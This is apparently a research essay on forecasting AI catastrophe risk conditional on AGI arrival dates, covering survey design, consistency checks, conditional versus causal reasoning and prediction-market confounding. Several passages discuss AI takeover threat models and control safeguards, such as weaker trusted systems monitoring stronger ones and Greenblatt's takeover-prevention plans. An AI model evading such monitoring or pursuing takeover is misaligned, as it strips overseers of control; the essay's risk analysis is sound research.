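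Reciprocal scoring would let organisers score the answers for all five arrival periods immediately, including periods in which AGI never arrives. But it would also reward shared mistakes. If every forecaster wrongly believed that later arrival was safer, those who predicted that the others' risk estimates would fall with later arrival would get excellent scores. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using the same kind of score for judgements about how insightful an explanation is. For explanations of why risk falls or rises with the arrival date, this method would show which ones forecasters expect others to find insightful, but not which are correct.

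### Checking that one person's figures fit together

Consistency can be checked using only one person's answers. If all the questions use the same outcome and deadline, the risks the person gives for each arrival date, weighted by the probability they assign to that date, must add up to their stated overall risk. Lifland's answers in the 2022 poll do, to within half a percentage point.

Gita, an imaginary forecaster, thinks only AGI could cause the catastrophe. She gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2035, a 40% chance of arriving later and a 40% chance of never arriving. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if AGI arrives early and 10% if it arrives late. These figures imply an overall risk of 10%, with 6 percentage points from early arrival and 4 from late arrival. If she has also said that the overall risk is 4%, at least one of her figures must be wrong. The contradiction doesn't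 show which one, but she can review her figures and decide.

Someone who knows nothing about AI can pass this test by doing the arithmetic, so a pass is not evidence of accuracy. Simple checks still help find careless answers. In their 2021 experiment, Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of the 1,479 people who completed the survey because their estimates were in an impossible order on at least two questions. An example would be giving a 25% chance that the temperature stays below 20 degrees and a 75% chance that it stays below 18.

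The tournament's participants were never asked for a full risk-by-date curve, but their answers allow a rough version of the test with two cases:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if it did. Multiplying these accounts for 0.13 percentage points of the stated overall risk of 0.225%. The remaining 0.095 points must come from worlds without AGI by 2070. Those worlds have a probability of 87%, so the risk within them is 0.095% divided by 0.87, or about 0.11%.

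These figures are consistent, because AGI that arrives after 2070, or weaker AI, could account for the 0.11%. They would have been inconsistent if the chance of AGI by 2070 had been above 22.5%, because that case alone would then have contributed more than the stated total. The AI specialists' figures are also consistent. Their 20% chance of AGI by 2070 and 6% risk if it arrives contribute 1.2 percentage points to a stated total of 2%. The remaining 0.8 points imply a 1% risk in worlds without AGI by then.

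Both results are rough because they multiply medians. Three imaginary forecasters, each with perfectly consistent figures, show how this can mislead.

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI by 2070 | Risk if it arrives | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Second | 13% | 0.5% | 0.065% |
| Third | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Median | 13% | 1% | 0.2% |

The median contribution is 0.2%, but multiplying the median chance by the median risk gives only 0.13%. If the superforecasters' answers had this pattern, AGI by 2070 would account for nearly all of their 0.225% estimate, leaving almost no risk in worlds without AGI by then.

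The outcomes don't match either, since the 1% covers extinction from any cause and the 0.225% covers only disasters caused by AI. If AI accounted for only half of the 1%, the contribution from AGI by 2070 would fall to 0.065%, and the risk without AGI by 2070 would rise to about 0.18%. AGI by 2070 would then make an AI-caused extinction less than three times as likely, rather than nine times as likely. Applying the test to each person's answers separately would solve the problem with medians but not the mismatch in outcomes.

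### A better questionnaire

A new survey could avoid most of these problems by using the same definitions in every question. The definition of AGI should specify what the system can do and at what cost, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's does, so that respondents imagine a similar system in 2028 and in 2060. Catastrophe could mean AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Covering permanent loss of control as well would require a separate set of questions.

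A question should cover the same number of years after AGI arrives, whatever the arrival date. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI brings a 1% risk of catastrophe in each year after it arrives, regardless of when that is. If the question closes in 2100, the forecaster should answer about 48% for AGI that arrives 65 years before the close, but 14% for AGI that arrives 15 years before it. If the question instead covers the first 30 years after arrival, the answer is 26% in both cases. Such a question might read: "If AGI arrives in the 2030s, how likely is AI to cause this catastrophe within 30 years of its arrival?"

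The same people should also give the probability that AGI arrives in each period, with "never" as an option and a total of 100%. The consistency test also needs a matching question about overall risk: "How likely is it that AGI will arrive and that AI will then cause this catastrophe within 30 years?" Respondents should answer it first, so that the questions about individual periods don't prompt them to calculate the total. If the weighted total differs from this answer, the survey could show respondents both figures and let them revise their answers, while keeping the original ones. The form should accept fractions of a percent so that respondents can enter a risk such as 0.2%.

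Half the respondents could see the periods in reverse order, which would show whether the layout encourages falling curves. Unlike the forum users in 2022, all respondents should answer in private and see other people's figures only after the survey closes. Reciprocal scoring would also require this privacy, since anyone who could look up the other answers would not need to predict them.

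## What an assumed arrival date implies about the world

Even when a survey defines AGI and catastrophe exactly, respondents have to imagine the rest of the world in which AGI arrives. A forecaster told to suppose that AGI arrives in 2029, for example, has to work out how that could have happened. Their risk estimate then depends on the methods, companies, laws and safety research they imagine, and two people given the same date may imagine quite different ones.

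### Arrival by 2030

AGI that arrives within about four years will probably be an extension of today's systems, because a new way of building AI would have little time to overtake them. Forethought counts this in favour of early arrival, because current models are first trained on human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values that later training can build on. An AI that had learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would probably be much harder to teach. Late arrival makes it more likely that another approach will replace the present one, and if the present approach is unusually safe, its replacement could well be less safe. Forethought calls this the most convincing argument against its view that longer timelines carry less takeover risk, but it still holds that view.

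Kokotajlo makes two points in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that weaken the argument, although he was discussing the pace of progress rather than safety. Since 2024, companies have greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and he expects it to eventually use most of the computing power in training. As its share grows, models may become a little more like the StarCraft player. He also expects new approaches to follow soon after AI has dramatically sped up AI research. Today's methods could then produce AGI, and an unfamiliar method could produce the superintelligence that follows.

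The kind of progress that makes early arrival likely may also affect the risk. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), Greenblatt nearly doubled the probability that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%, because AI systems had become able to do many very large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that much AI research suits training on easily checked tasks, because a result such as a faster training run is easy to measure. Nobody has such a simple measure of whether an AI is safe, so AGI that arrived by this route might be better at making AI more capable than at making it safe. Greenblatt expects the skills to carry over fairly well to other research, though, which would reduce this difference.

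If arrival is early, today's leading companies will also probably still be ahead. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects one of the current American front-runners to do it, while governments still use little AI and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. Safety researchers have close ties to these companies, and many work for them, so the companies are fairly likely to use the methods those researchers develop. By 2035 or 2045, a government project might be in the lead, and safety researchers might find it much harder to influence. This is a reason to think early arrival is less dangerous than it would otherwise be.

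Lifland's experience writing *AI 2027* suggests a reason to think it more dangerous. In the scenario's better ending, the leading American company slows down to make its AI safer, but has only a few months because China is close behind. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write an ending that would still go well if the safety work took much longer, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic and gave the developers that much time.

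Early arrival leaves less time for safety research, which both Lifland and Forethought think raises the risk. Forecasters agree more on the direction of this effect than on that of any other feature of early arrival. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which has supported much of this research, at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates the community would be between two and six times as large after eight more years, and between 6 and 55 times as large after 18. The highest figure is implausible, and Forethought itself warns that the movement could fizzle out or lose its money. Early arrival also limits how much good the existing money can do. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety in a couple of years, because new projects need time to hire and train people.

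Some forecasters have thought that safety research greatly reduces the risk. In a November 2020 online poll, LessWrong users estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI, and then the chance if the whole AI alignment research community stopped work that day. Kokotajlo answered 53% and 93%. When another user questioned the gap, he replied that he had made both judgements quickly and that the 53% might be too optimistic. If he was even roughly right, a forecaster who assumes AGI in 2029 has to judge how much of that research would be finished by then.

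The remaining feature is how fast AI improves after it arrives. Forethought thinks that early arrival probably goes with fast improvement, and that fast improvement makes AI takeover more likely. It believes the most promising safeguards use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, harden important computer systems against attack and help with alignment research. If capabilities rise quickly, the trusted systems soon fall too far behind to do this well, and people have less time to react to what they find.

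### The many histories behind late arrival

A forecaster who assumes that AGI arrives in the 2040s has to explain why it took so long, and the possible explanations have little in common.

A late arrival date may mean that progress was slow all along. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. That forecast doesn't depend on an accident or war delaying progress. Lifland gives another reason for a long wait, which is that growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers will slow a lot in the 2030s. If progress were slow, people would have lived with capable AI for many years before AGI arrived. Forethought expects that governments and companies would then be better prepared and safety researchers would have learned more, so slow progress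 tends to lower the risk.

AI researchers may instead run into technical obstacles. Respondents to the 2020 poll gave a combined 29% chance that another "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, would come before AGI. They also gave a 25% chance that AGI would need more than three further breakthroughs as important as deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. In 2025, Kokotajlo thought the two most plausible limits of current systems were that they don't keep learning while they work and that they need far more data than people do. A breakthrough that removed such a limit might be safer or more dangerous than today's methods, but safety researchers would probably have had less practice with it.

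War could delay AGI by destroying chip factories or cutting off chip supplies, and it might also leave countries less willing to cooperate on safety afterwards. Even if war isn't the cause, a later arrival prolongs the years before superintelligence, which Forethought thinks may be unusually dangerous because AI will make it easier to engineer pandemics and countries may fight over who gets ahead.

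The note quantifies this danger with its two authors' estimates of the risk, over roughly the next century, of a global catastrophe other than AI takeover or an extreme seizure of power, assuming that the world avoids both.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 2035 | 4% | 3% |
| 2045 | 5% | 4.5% |

The authors call these figures guesses, but both columns rise. Some of these disasters, such as a pandemic designed with AI's help, would count as AI catastrophes in a broadly worded survey. A respondent who thinks later arrival makes takeover less likely but these other disasters more likely could therefore give an answer that combines both effects.

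A ban is the remaining explanation, and Kokotajlo used one to explain his answers in 2022.

### Kokotajlo's strange worlds

In a comment under elifland's poll, Kokotajlo wrote that he was surprised his estimates for late arrival came out as high as 50%, because he had often said that humanity would probably be OK if Cotra and Paul Christiano were right about timelines. He still thought so, and would have put the overall risk below 50% if he had shared Cotra's timelines.

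But he expected AGI much sooner than Cotra did, and he realised that supposing AGI arrives in 2042 doesn't mean supposing Cotra was right. The worlds in which it arrives that late include both the ones Cotra described and what he called "weird" worlds. In his example, a frightening AI accident in 2025 leads to a successful ban on AI, which lasts 15 years, until North Korea builds AGI.

He thought such a world would be more dangerous than Cotra's, although he found it hard to quantify the difference. After 15 years, AI would be cheaper to build, so more groups could build it. A larger "overhang" of computing power, unused for advanced AI, would also have accumulated. Whoever broke the ban could use it at once, and AI might then go from harmless to overwhelming very quickly.

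Another forecaster might judge the same history differently, because the accident would have convinced governments that the danger was real, and researchers might have spent the 15 years learning how to build AI safely. Kokotajlo's general point doesn't depend on whether he was right about bans. For anyone who expects AGI soon, a late date is evidence that something unusual happened, and the risk estimate for that date has to account for it.

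A forecaster's estimate of catastrophe risk if AGI arrives in the 2040s is an average of the risk across possible histories, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each history is given that arrival date.

Suppose two forecasters, Hugo and Ines, agree on how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in the 2040s after slow progress, a technical wall or a failed ban. They also agree on how likely a wall or a failed ban is to delay AGI until then. They disagree only about how likely slow progress is. Hugo thinks AGI is quite likely to arrive in the 2040s after decades of steady work, while Ines thinks it will arrive much sooner unless something delays it.

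| How AGI comes to arrive in the 2040s | Risk, according to both | Hugo's chance of this history | Ines's chance of this history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, steady progress | 15% | 40% | 2% |
| A technical wall, then a breakthrough | 35% | 6% | 6% |
| A ban that breaks down | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of arrival in the 2040s | | 50% | 12% |
| Risk if AGI arrives in the 2040s | | 21% | 40% |

Under the survey's assumption of arrival in the 2040s, Hugo's 40% for slow progress becomes 80%, because it is 40 of his total of 50 percentage points. For Ines, slow progress accounts for only a sixth of the total, the technical wall for half and the failed ban for a third. Her answer is therefore nearly twice as high as Hugo's.

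The shapes of their curves differ too. If both put the risk at 50% for arrival before 2030, Hugo's odds of catastrophe fall 3.8-fold by the 2040s and Ines's only 1.5-fold. The two agree about the danger in every history, but someone comparing their curves might conclude that Hugo expects extra time to achieve more. Ines's answer could also change without new evidence about safety. If AI has improved slowly but steadily by 2035, with no wall and no ban, she will give slow progress more weight, and her answer for the 2040s will fall towards 15%.

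Real forecasters differ similarly. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Lifland gave a 10% chance that even the full automation of coding would come after 2085. Although they work together and share a model, a late date should surprise Kokotajlo more and give him more reason to look for a strange explanation.

Early dates can also be surprising. Arrival by 2030 fits what Kokotajlo already expects. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave answers in spring 2026 that implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so that expert would have to imagine an unexpected breakthrough or a sudden acceleration. This could explain part of any difference between their estimates of the risk if AGI arrives by 2030.

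### Does early arrival mean faster progress afterwards?

If AGI that arrives earlier tends to improve faster, a forecaster who thinks fast improvement is dangerous should give a higher risk for earlier dates. Working out how much higher requires estimates of how much fast improvement raises the risk and how much an earlier date raises the chance of fast improvement.

The 2020 poll asked about the first in two questions, each on the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. One assumed that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, which means growth of about 19% a year before growth of 100%. The other assumed a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it. The original wording mistakenly referred to a doubling of economic *growth*, which a rise from 0.5% to 1% a year would satisfy, so the poll's author added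 corrected versions alongside the originals.

One respondent checked their answers for consistency. Their first guess for the fast case was 41%, but their answers on the overall risk, the chance of each kind of growth and the slow case implied 47.6%. Another thought AI would quite possibly kill everyone before the economy could grow that quickly, so both questions left out the worst cases. Growth-based definitions of transformative AI can have the same problem. The growth questions also didn't mention arrival dates, so they can't show whether early AGI would bring fast growth.

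Forecasts that start from a date are more useful here. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task a top company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their median forecast was that superintelligence would follow about a year later, even with no increase in the computing power used for training. They didn't publish a matching forecast for a superhuman coder arriving in 2035, so the one-year figure doesn't show what difference the date makes.

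AI Futures Project's newer model, which replaced that forecast in December 2025, allows the comparison. AI Futures Project ran the model many times with different assumptions, and each run produced an arrival date and a speed. One measure of speed is how quickly AI's contribution to research doubles once AI does all the research, if only its judgement about which experiments to run improves. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the next two take about four and three months, and progress explodes within two years unless it reaches some limit. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the next two take about seven and nine months, and progress slows unless more computing power becomes available.

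The *AI 2027* forecast used a figure of about 0.7. In the new model, 17% of all runs are at least that fast, compared with 35% of runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Early arrival and speed are linked partly because the same assumptions about automation affect progress before and after that milestone, and partly because the modellers assumed that rapid improvement in coding goes together with rapid improvement in research judgement. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on speed than on dates.

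Even if the link is real, it can explain only part of the fall in risk estimates. A forecaster who puts the risk at 60% in the fast runs and 30% in the rest would put it at 40.5% if the superhuman coder arrives in 2027 (0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 30%) and 35.1% across all dates, a difference of about five points. If catastrophe were certain in the fast runs and impossible in the others, the difference would still be only 18 points. Comparing 2027 with late dates alone would widen the difference somewhat, because the figure for all runs includes the early ones. The typical respondent to the 2022 poll put the risk 40 points lower for arrival after 2060 than for arrival in the late 2020s, so most respondents must have had other reasons as well.

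Kokotajlo isn't sure that later arrival implies slower takeoff. He wrote in December 2025 that part of him expects takeoff to be *extremely* fast if AGI comes late, because vast computing power will have accumulated by then and the first methods to reach AGI will probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for rapid gains. He made a similar point about overhang in 2022, but only for a world with a ban.

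Lifland gave AXRP a median forecast of two years from fully automated coding to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. Slower takeoffs felt less pressing to Lifland because people could still do something about them later.

Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research fully in about 2030 or 2031, and then to make four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. The interview with Dwarkesh Patel also contains arguments that bear on other arrival dates. Patel suggested that researchers will have made most of the easy discoveries by 2030, so further progress will depend on much harder ones. If so, progress will be slower the later AI takes over the research. Greenblatt said Patel could be right, but thought AI research depended less on deep ideas than mathematics does, and more on trying many small improvements. Greenblatt also said that plentiful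 computing power lets researchers run more experiments and get past mistakes in how they set them up. Computing power will presumably be more plentiful in 2040 than in 2030, which would favour faster progress after a late arrival.

Other forecasts of the date don't cover what happens afterwards, so a respondent who uses one still has to judge that separately. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, covers only the time until AI can do AI research. The model doesn't treat research judgement as a separate skill from programming, and METR warns that if superhuman judgement made AI development vastly more efficient, progress after that point could be faster than the model predicts.

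### How much can turn on effort

How governments and companies respond may matter more than any of these features. Greenblatt's five plans for preventing AI takeover each assume a different level of political will.

Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely and spend ten years on safety while AI improves slowly and under control. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work. Under Plan C, a single leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work, then hands much of the remaining work over to AI systems sooner than anyone would like. Under Plan D, only a small team inside a company works on safety, with limited computing power and little support from the company's leaders. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

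The overall risk of takeover depends heavily on which plan people follow, because the risk is 68 points higher under Plan E than under Plan A. Each ten points of probability moved from Plan E to Plan A lower the overall risk by 6.8 points. In the 2022 poll, Greenblatt's estimate was 25 points lower for arrival after 2060 than for arrival in the late 2020s. Moving 37 points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the risk by the same amount without changing the assumed date. Few people would expect political will to shift that far in a year or two, but two forecasters could easily disagree about it by that much.

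Expected effort also depends on the arrival date. Forethought expects governments and philanthropists to spend more on preventing takeover if they have longer to notice the danger. A forecaster might consider only Plans A and E, give Plan A a 10% chance if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 40% chance if it arrives in the 2040s, and accept Greenblatt's two figures at both dates. Their risk estimate would be 68% for the early date and 48% for the late one. The estimate falls by 20 points even though the forecaster thinks AGI is equally dangerous at both dates for any given level of effort.

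Safety work can also delay arrival, since a world that follows Plan A spends ten years on safety and so reaches superintelligence later than it otherwise would. Late arrival may mean that governments took the danger seriously, or that a war or a failed technology slowed progress. A survey could separate these cases by asking forecasters to estimate the risk for each arrival period twice, once assuming a strong international effort and once assuming almost none.

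## Why the gap between early and late arrival is not the effect of delay

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 44% if AGI arrives by 2030 and at 22% if it arrives later. The same forecaster may think that holding AGI back until after 2030 would not reduce the risk. A late arrival would be evidence about the world, for example that AGI was hard to build, and the forecaster takes this into account in the lower estimate. If AGI came late only because a treaty held it back, the late date would not be evidence of this kind.

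### Observing a late date and causing one

In the notation used in the literature on causation, P(C | late) is the probability of a catastrophe given that AGI arrives late, while P(C | do(late)) is the probability of a catastrophe if someone makes it arrive late. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) explains the difference with a sprinkler that tends to run in dry seasons. Anyone who sees it running can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who switches it on can't infer either, because the season didn't influence their choice.

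Their method uses one equation for each variable to describe what determines it. To work out the effect of switching the sprinkler on, they replace the equation that links the sprinkler to the season with "on" and leave the other equations unchanged. The pavement still gets wet, but a dry season is no more likely than before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency that makes her more likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. Her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on days when she doesn't. Yet bananas don't cause her migraines, and if something unrelated to the deficiency determined whether she ate one, the chance would be 26% either way.

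The difficulty of building AGI could affect both when it arrives and how dangerous it is. If so, early arrival and high risk will go together even if the date itself has no effect on risk.

### A delay that changes nothing

Jonas, an imaginary forecaster, thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. He thinks it would be more dangerous if it were easy to build, perhaps because it would then improve faster after it arrived.

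| | AGI is easy to build | AGI is hard to build |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is our world | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that AGI arrives by 2030 | 60% | 10% |
| Risk, whenever it arrives | 50% | 10% |

Jonas gives a 30% chance to an easy world with AGI by 2030 and a 5% chance to a hard world with AGI by then. If AGI arrives by 2030, the probability of an easy world is therefore 30/35, or 86%, and the risk is 44%. Jonas gives a 20% chance to an easy world with later arrival and a 45% chance to a hard world with later arrival. If AGI arrives later, the probability of an easy world is therefore 20/65, or 31%, and the risk is 22%.

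Now suppose a treaty prevents AGI from arriving by 2030. The risk is still 50% if AGI is easy to build and 10% if it is hard, and the treaty doesn't affect which is true. So Jonas's overall risk is 30% with or without the treaty.

The two calculations differ only in how they weight the possible worlds, w:

P(C | late) = Σ P(w | late) × P(C | late, w)

P(C | do(late)) = Σ P(w) × P(C | late, w)

Someone who learns that AGI arrived late should shift weight towards the worlds where late arrival is common, but someone who causes the delay should keep their original weights. The second formula works only if the description of each world includes everything that affects both the date and the risk.

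Jonas's odds of catastrophe fall by a factor of 2.8 between early and late arrival. In the 2022 poll, Greenblatt's fell by a factor of 2.9 between the late 2020s and the period after 2060. A drop as steep as a real forecaster's can therefore occur without any benefit from delay, although that doesn't mean Greenblatt's drop arose this way.

Respondents to that poll seem to have reasoned in both ways. Lifland explained a gently falling curve mostly by what people would do with extra time, which is a judgement about the effect of delay. Kokotajlo's comment about a failed ban concerned what one could infer from a late date. Both kinds of reasoning probably contributed to the poll's typical fall of 40 points and to the fivefold gap between the expert panel's slow and rapid worlds.

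### A delay that helps although the curve is flat

The opposite can happen too. Kira, another imaginary forecaster, is unsure whether today's methods can produce AGI or whether it will take an unfamiliar method, which would be slower to arrive and more dangerous. She thinks that in either case, arrival after 2030 would allow enough extra safety research to lower the risk by ten percentage points.

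| | Today's methods are enough | AGI needs an unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is our world | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that AGI arrives by 2030 | 75% | 25% |
| Risk if it arrives by 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| Risk if it arrives later | 10% | 30% |

If AGI arrives by 2030, it probably came from today's methods, and Kira's estimate of the risk is 25% (0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40%). If it arrives later, it probably needed the unfamiliar method, and her estimate is again 25% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30%). Her estimate for each method is 10 percentage points lower if AGI arrives later, but her overall curve is flat, so a reader might conclude that she sees no point in delay.

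But a treaty that kept AGI from arriving by 2030 would lower the risk by ten percentage points in every case where AGI would otherwise have arrived by then. Kira gives those cases a 50% chance, so the treaty would reduce her overall risk from 25% to 20%. Her curve doesn't show this benefit because late arrival is more common in the more dangerous world. A drug can look useless for the same reason if doctors give it mainly to their sickest patients.

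### Alexander's estimates for an AI pause

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a set of forecasts in June 2026 that separates the two kinds of judgement unusually clearly. *My AI Opinions* gives a 15% chance that, if the United States decided at the time of writing to seek an AI pause and approached China, the talks would produce a well-designed one, meaning a pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. Alexander was imagining that American political will changed by magic, without the disasters that might really change it.

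The 15% is therefore an estimate of P(pause | do(the US wants one)). This is similar to David Lewis's proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to treat such a supposition as coming true through a minor miracle that leaves the past unchanged. If the United States instead came to want a pause because of a frightening AI accident, the accident would probably have frightened China too, and the talks might have more than a 15% chance of success.

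Alexander also gave a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to such a pause before the "point of no return", when people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This forecast is unconditional, so it includes the possibility that the United States never wants a pause. But it also covers many more years, during which the government could change or accidents could happen.

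Before he thought a pause realistic, Alexander put his p(doom) at 20%. He considers whether a 40% chance of a pause should reduce this to 12%, and decides that it shouldn't. He argues that pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, because longer timelines and more warning shots raise the chances of both a pause and successful alignment. He also argues that a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and postponing it doesn't lower p(doom). He guesses that the risk is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% once he allows for the chance of one, and he rounds both to 20%.

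A small example shows how much each reason could matter. Suppose half of possible worlds have a 30% risk and a 20% chance of a pause, and the other half have a 10% risk and a 60% chance of a pause. The averages are then Alexander's 20% risk and 40% chance of a pause. If pauses did nothing, the risk would still be 15% in worlds with a pause and 23% in worlds without one. If a pause removed all risk, the overall risk would fall to 14%, only two points above the 12% from the simple calculation. So most of Alexander's reluctance to lower his estimate must come from his doubt that a pause would remove the danger.

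He also estimates that the risk would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that had plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team that its company rushed and treated as an afterthought. This is an estimate of an effect, since it compares what the two teams would achieve. But the teams differ in skill and resources as well as time, so the effect of time alone is presumably smaller. The company might go on neglecting the mediocre team throughout a five-year delay.

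Delay also leaves more time for other disasters. For a 30-year pause, Alexander guesses a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline, or about half a point a year in total. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that each year of delay lowers AI risk by one point, and that delay therefore reduces total risk as long as the other dangers add less than that each year. By Alexander's figures, a pause would reduce total risk at first. But at one point a year, his entire 20% AI risk would be gone after 20 years, and further delay would only add to the other dangers.

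The two sources' estimates of those dangers differ greatly. The paper cites Ord's estimate that nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, while Alexander puts the risk from nuclear war at 5% in 30 years. He calls his numbers fake, and he may be counting outcomes that Ord would not. He still thinks a pause would probably be worthwhile, and has little doubt that a pause of around five years would be.

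### The dispute over conditional markets

People who design prediction markets have argued about the same confusion for years. In a conditional market, traders get their money back unless a stated condition comes true. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to govern, a system he calls futarchy. Traders would bet on what national welfare would be with and without a policy, and the government would choose the option with the higher price.

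In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that prices in conditional prediction markets give the probability of A when B happens, P(A | B), while a decision requires the probability of A if we make B happen, P(A | do(B)). Suppose people bet on the chance of nuclear war if President Trump sends the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would include the danger that fighting between American and Russian forces escalates, which is an effect of the policy. It would also include the chance that a president willing to give that order was about to do other dangerous things. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with the first full statement of the objection.

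A market on AI catastrophe given a pause would have this problem, and the bias could go in either direction, because a pause might be a sign that governments cooperate well or that AI has just done something terrifying.

A conditional market can exaggerate the effect of a policy even when the policy works. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* gives the example of a law that would raise the chance of some event from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. The president commissions a study and signs the law only if the study finds the larger effect. The market price given the law is then 10%, but signing it without the study would give an average chance of 9%. Similarly, if governments pause AI only when researchers have a good use for the time, the pauses that happen will do more good than a pause chosen whether or not researchers could use it well.

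Hanson accepts that the two probabilities can differ, but thinks the problem is avoidable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the bias arises when traders set prices, new information then comes out, and someone uses it to decide. He discusses one of Dynomight's examples, which Bolton Bailey turned into a real experiment. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, the organiser reveals which kind coin B is a day before the markets close, and only the coin with the higher price is tossed.

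Before the reveal, traders bid much more for coin B, although it was slightly less likely to land heads. They had little to lose, because if it turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get refunds. Hanson agrees that such prices are misleading. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, and announcing each decision just before it is made, so that prices reflect what the decision-maker knows. If the timing is uncertain, "wait" can be one of the options.

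*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that the bias survives even if the market makes the decision. Its example is a rescue package that would help the economy, but traders expect the market to approve it only when a crisis is coming. They therefore expect lower welfare given approval than given rejection, and the market rejects a helpful policy. The same bias explains why Kira's curve is flat.

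Both sides agree that random decisions would help, because a coin toss does not depend on the state of the world. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the system would otherwise adopt. *Futarchy is parasitic* calculates that tossing a coin in 5% of cases removes only 5% of the link between a policy and the conditions that favour it, if all bets count. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes counting bets only when the decision was random, perhaps one time in a thousand, and refunding them otherwise. This isolates the policy's effect, but the market would need far larger stakes to interest traders, and the critics say rich participants could distort prices cheaply when refunds are almost certain.

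One commenter pointed out that the scheme works only if the decision-maker agrees to it. That limits its use here, since nobody can set AGI's arrival date by tossing a coin, and two governments are unlikely to settle a pause that way. In a survey, unlike a market, researchers can ask for the effect directly, because respondents' rewards don't depend on what happens in the worlds where the condition comes true. But nobody can check the answer, because nobody will ever see the same world with and without the delay.

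### Wordings that ask about delay

The word "if" leaves room for both readings. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting systems. His example asks how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. That question is about an effect, but a forecaster could easily answer it by picturing a world where the Democrats win, including whatever made them win. A question about delay could rule this out as follows:

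> Suppose the United States and China agree tomorrow to limit AI training, and AGI arrives five years later than it otherwise would. No accident or discovery led to the agreement, and AGI is as hard to build as you now believe. How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe within 30 years of AGI's arrival?

Respondents would also answer for the case where there is no agreement. The effect of the delay is the difference between their two answers. Jonas would say 30% both times, although he says 44% when asked to assume early arrival and 22% when asked to assume late arrival. The question specifies a delay of five years, instead of arrival in 2035, because respondents would again infer something from a fixed date about how hard AGI was to build.

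This wording measures the effect of a treaty, which might do more than delay AI's arrival. Inspectors might visit data centres, and the two countries might learn to trust each other. A second version could attribute the same delay to a shortage of chips. Comparing the two versions wouldn't perfectly isolate the effect of delay either, because a treaty that limited training but not chip production would leave a stock of unused computing power, and a shortage would not. The question should therefore state whether chip production continues and whether spending on safety research stays the same.

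It should also specify when the extra years come. Five years added now would go to researchers working with today's systems. Lifland suggested in 2022 that the extra time might be worth much more if it came once AI can do most alignment research but before it is too powerful to control. Forecasters could also estimate, in a separate question, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause between today and 30 years after AGI arrives, which would cover the other dangers of waiting.

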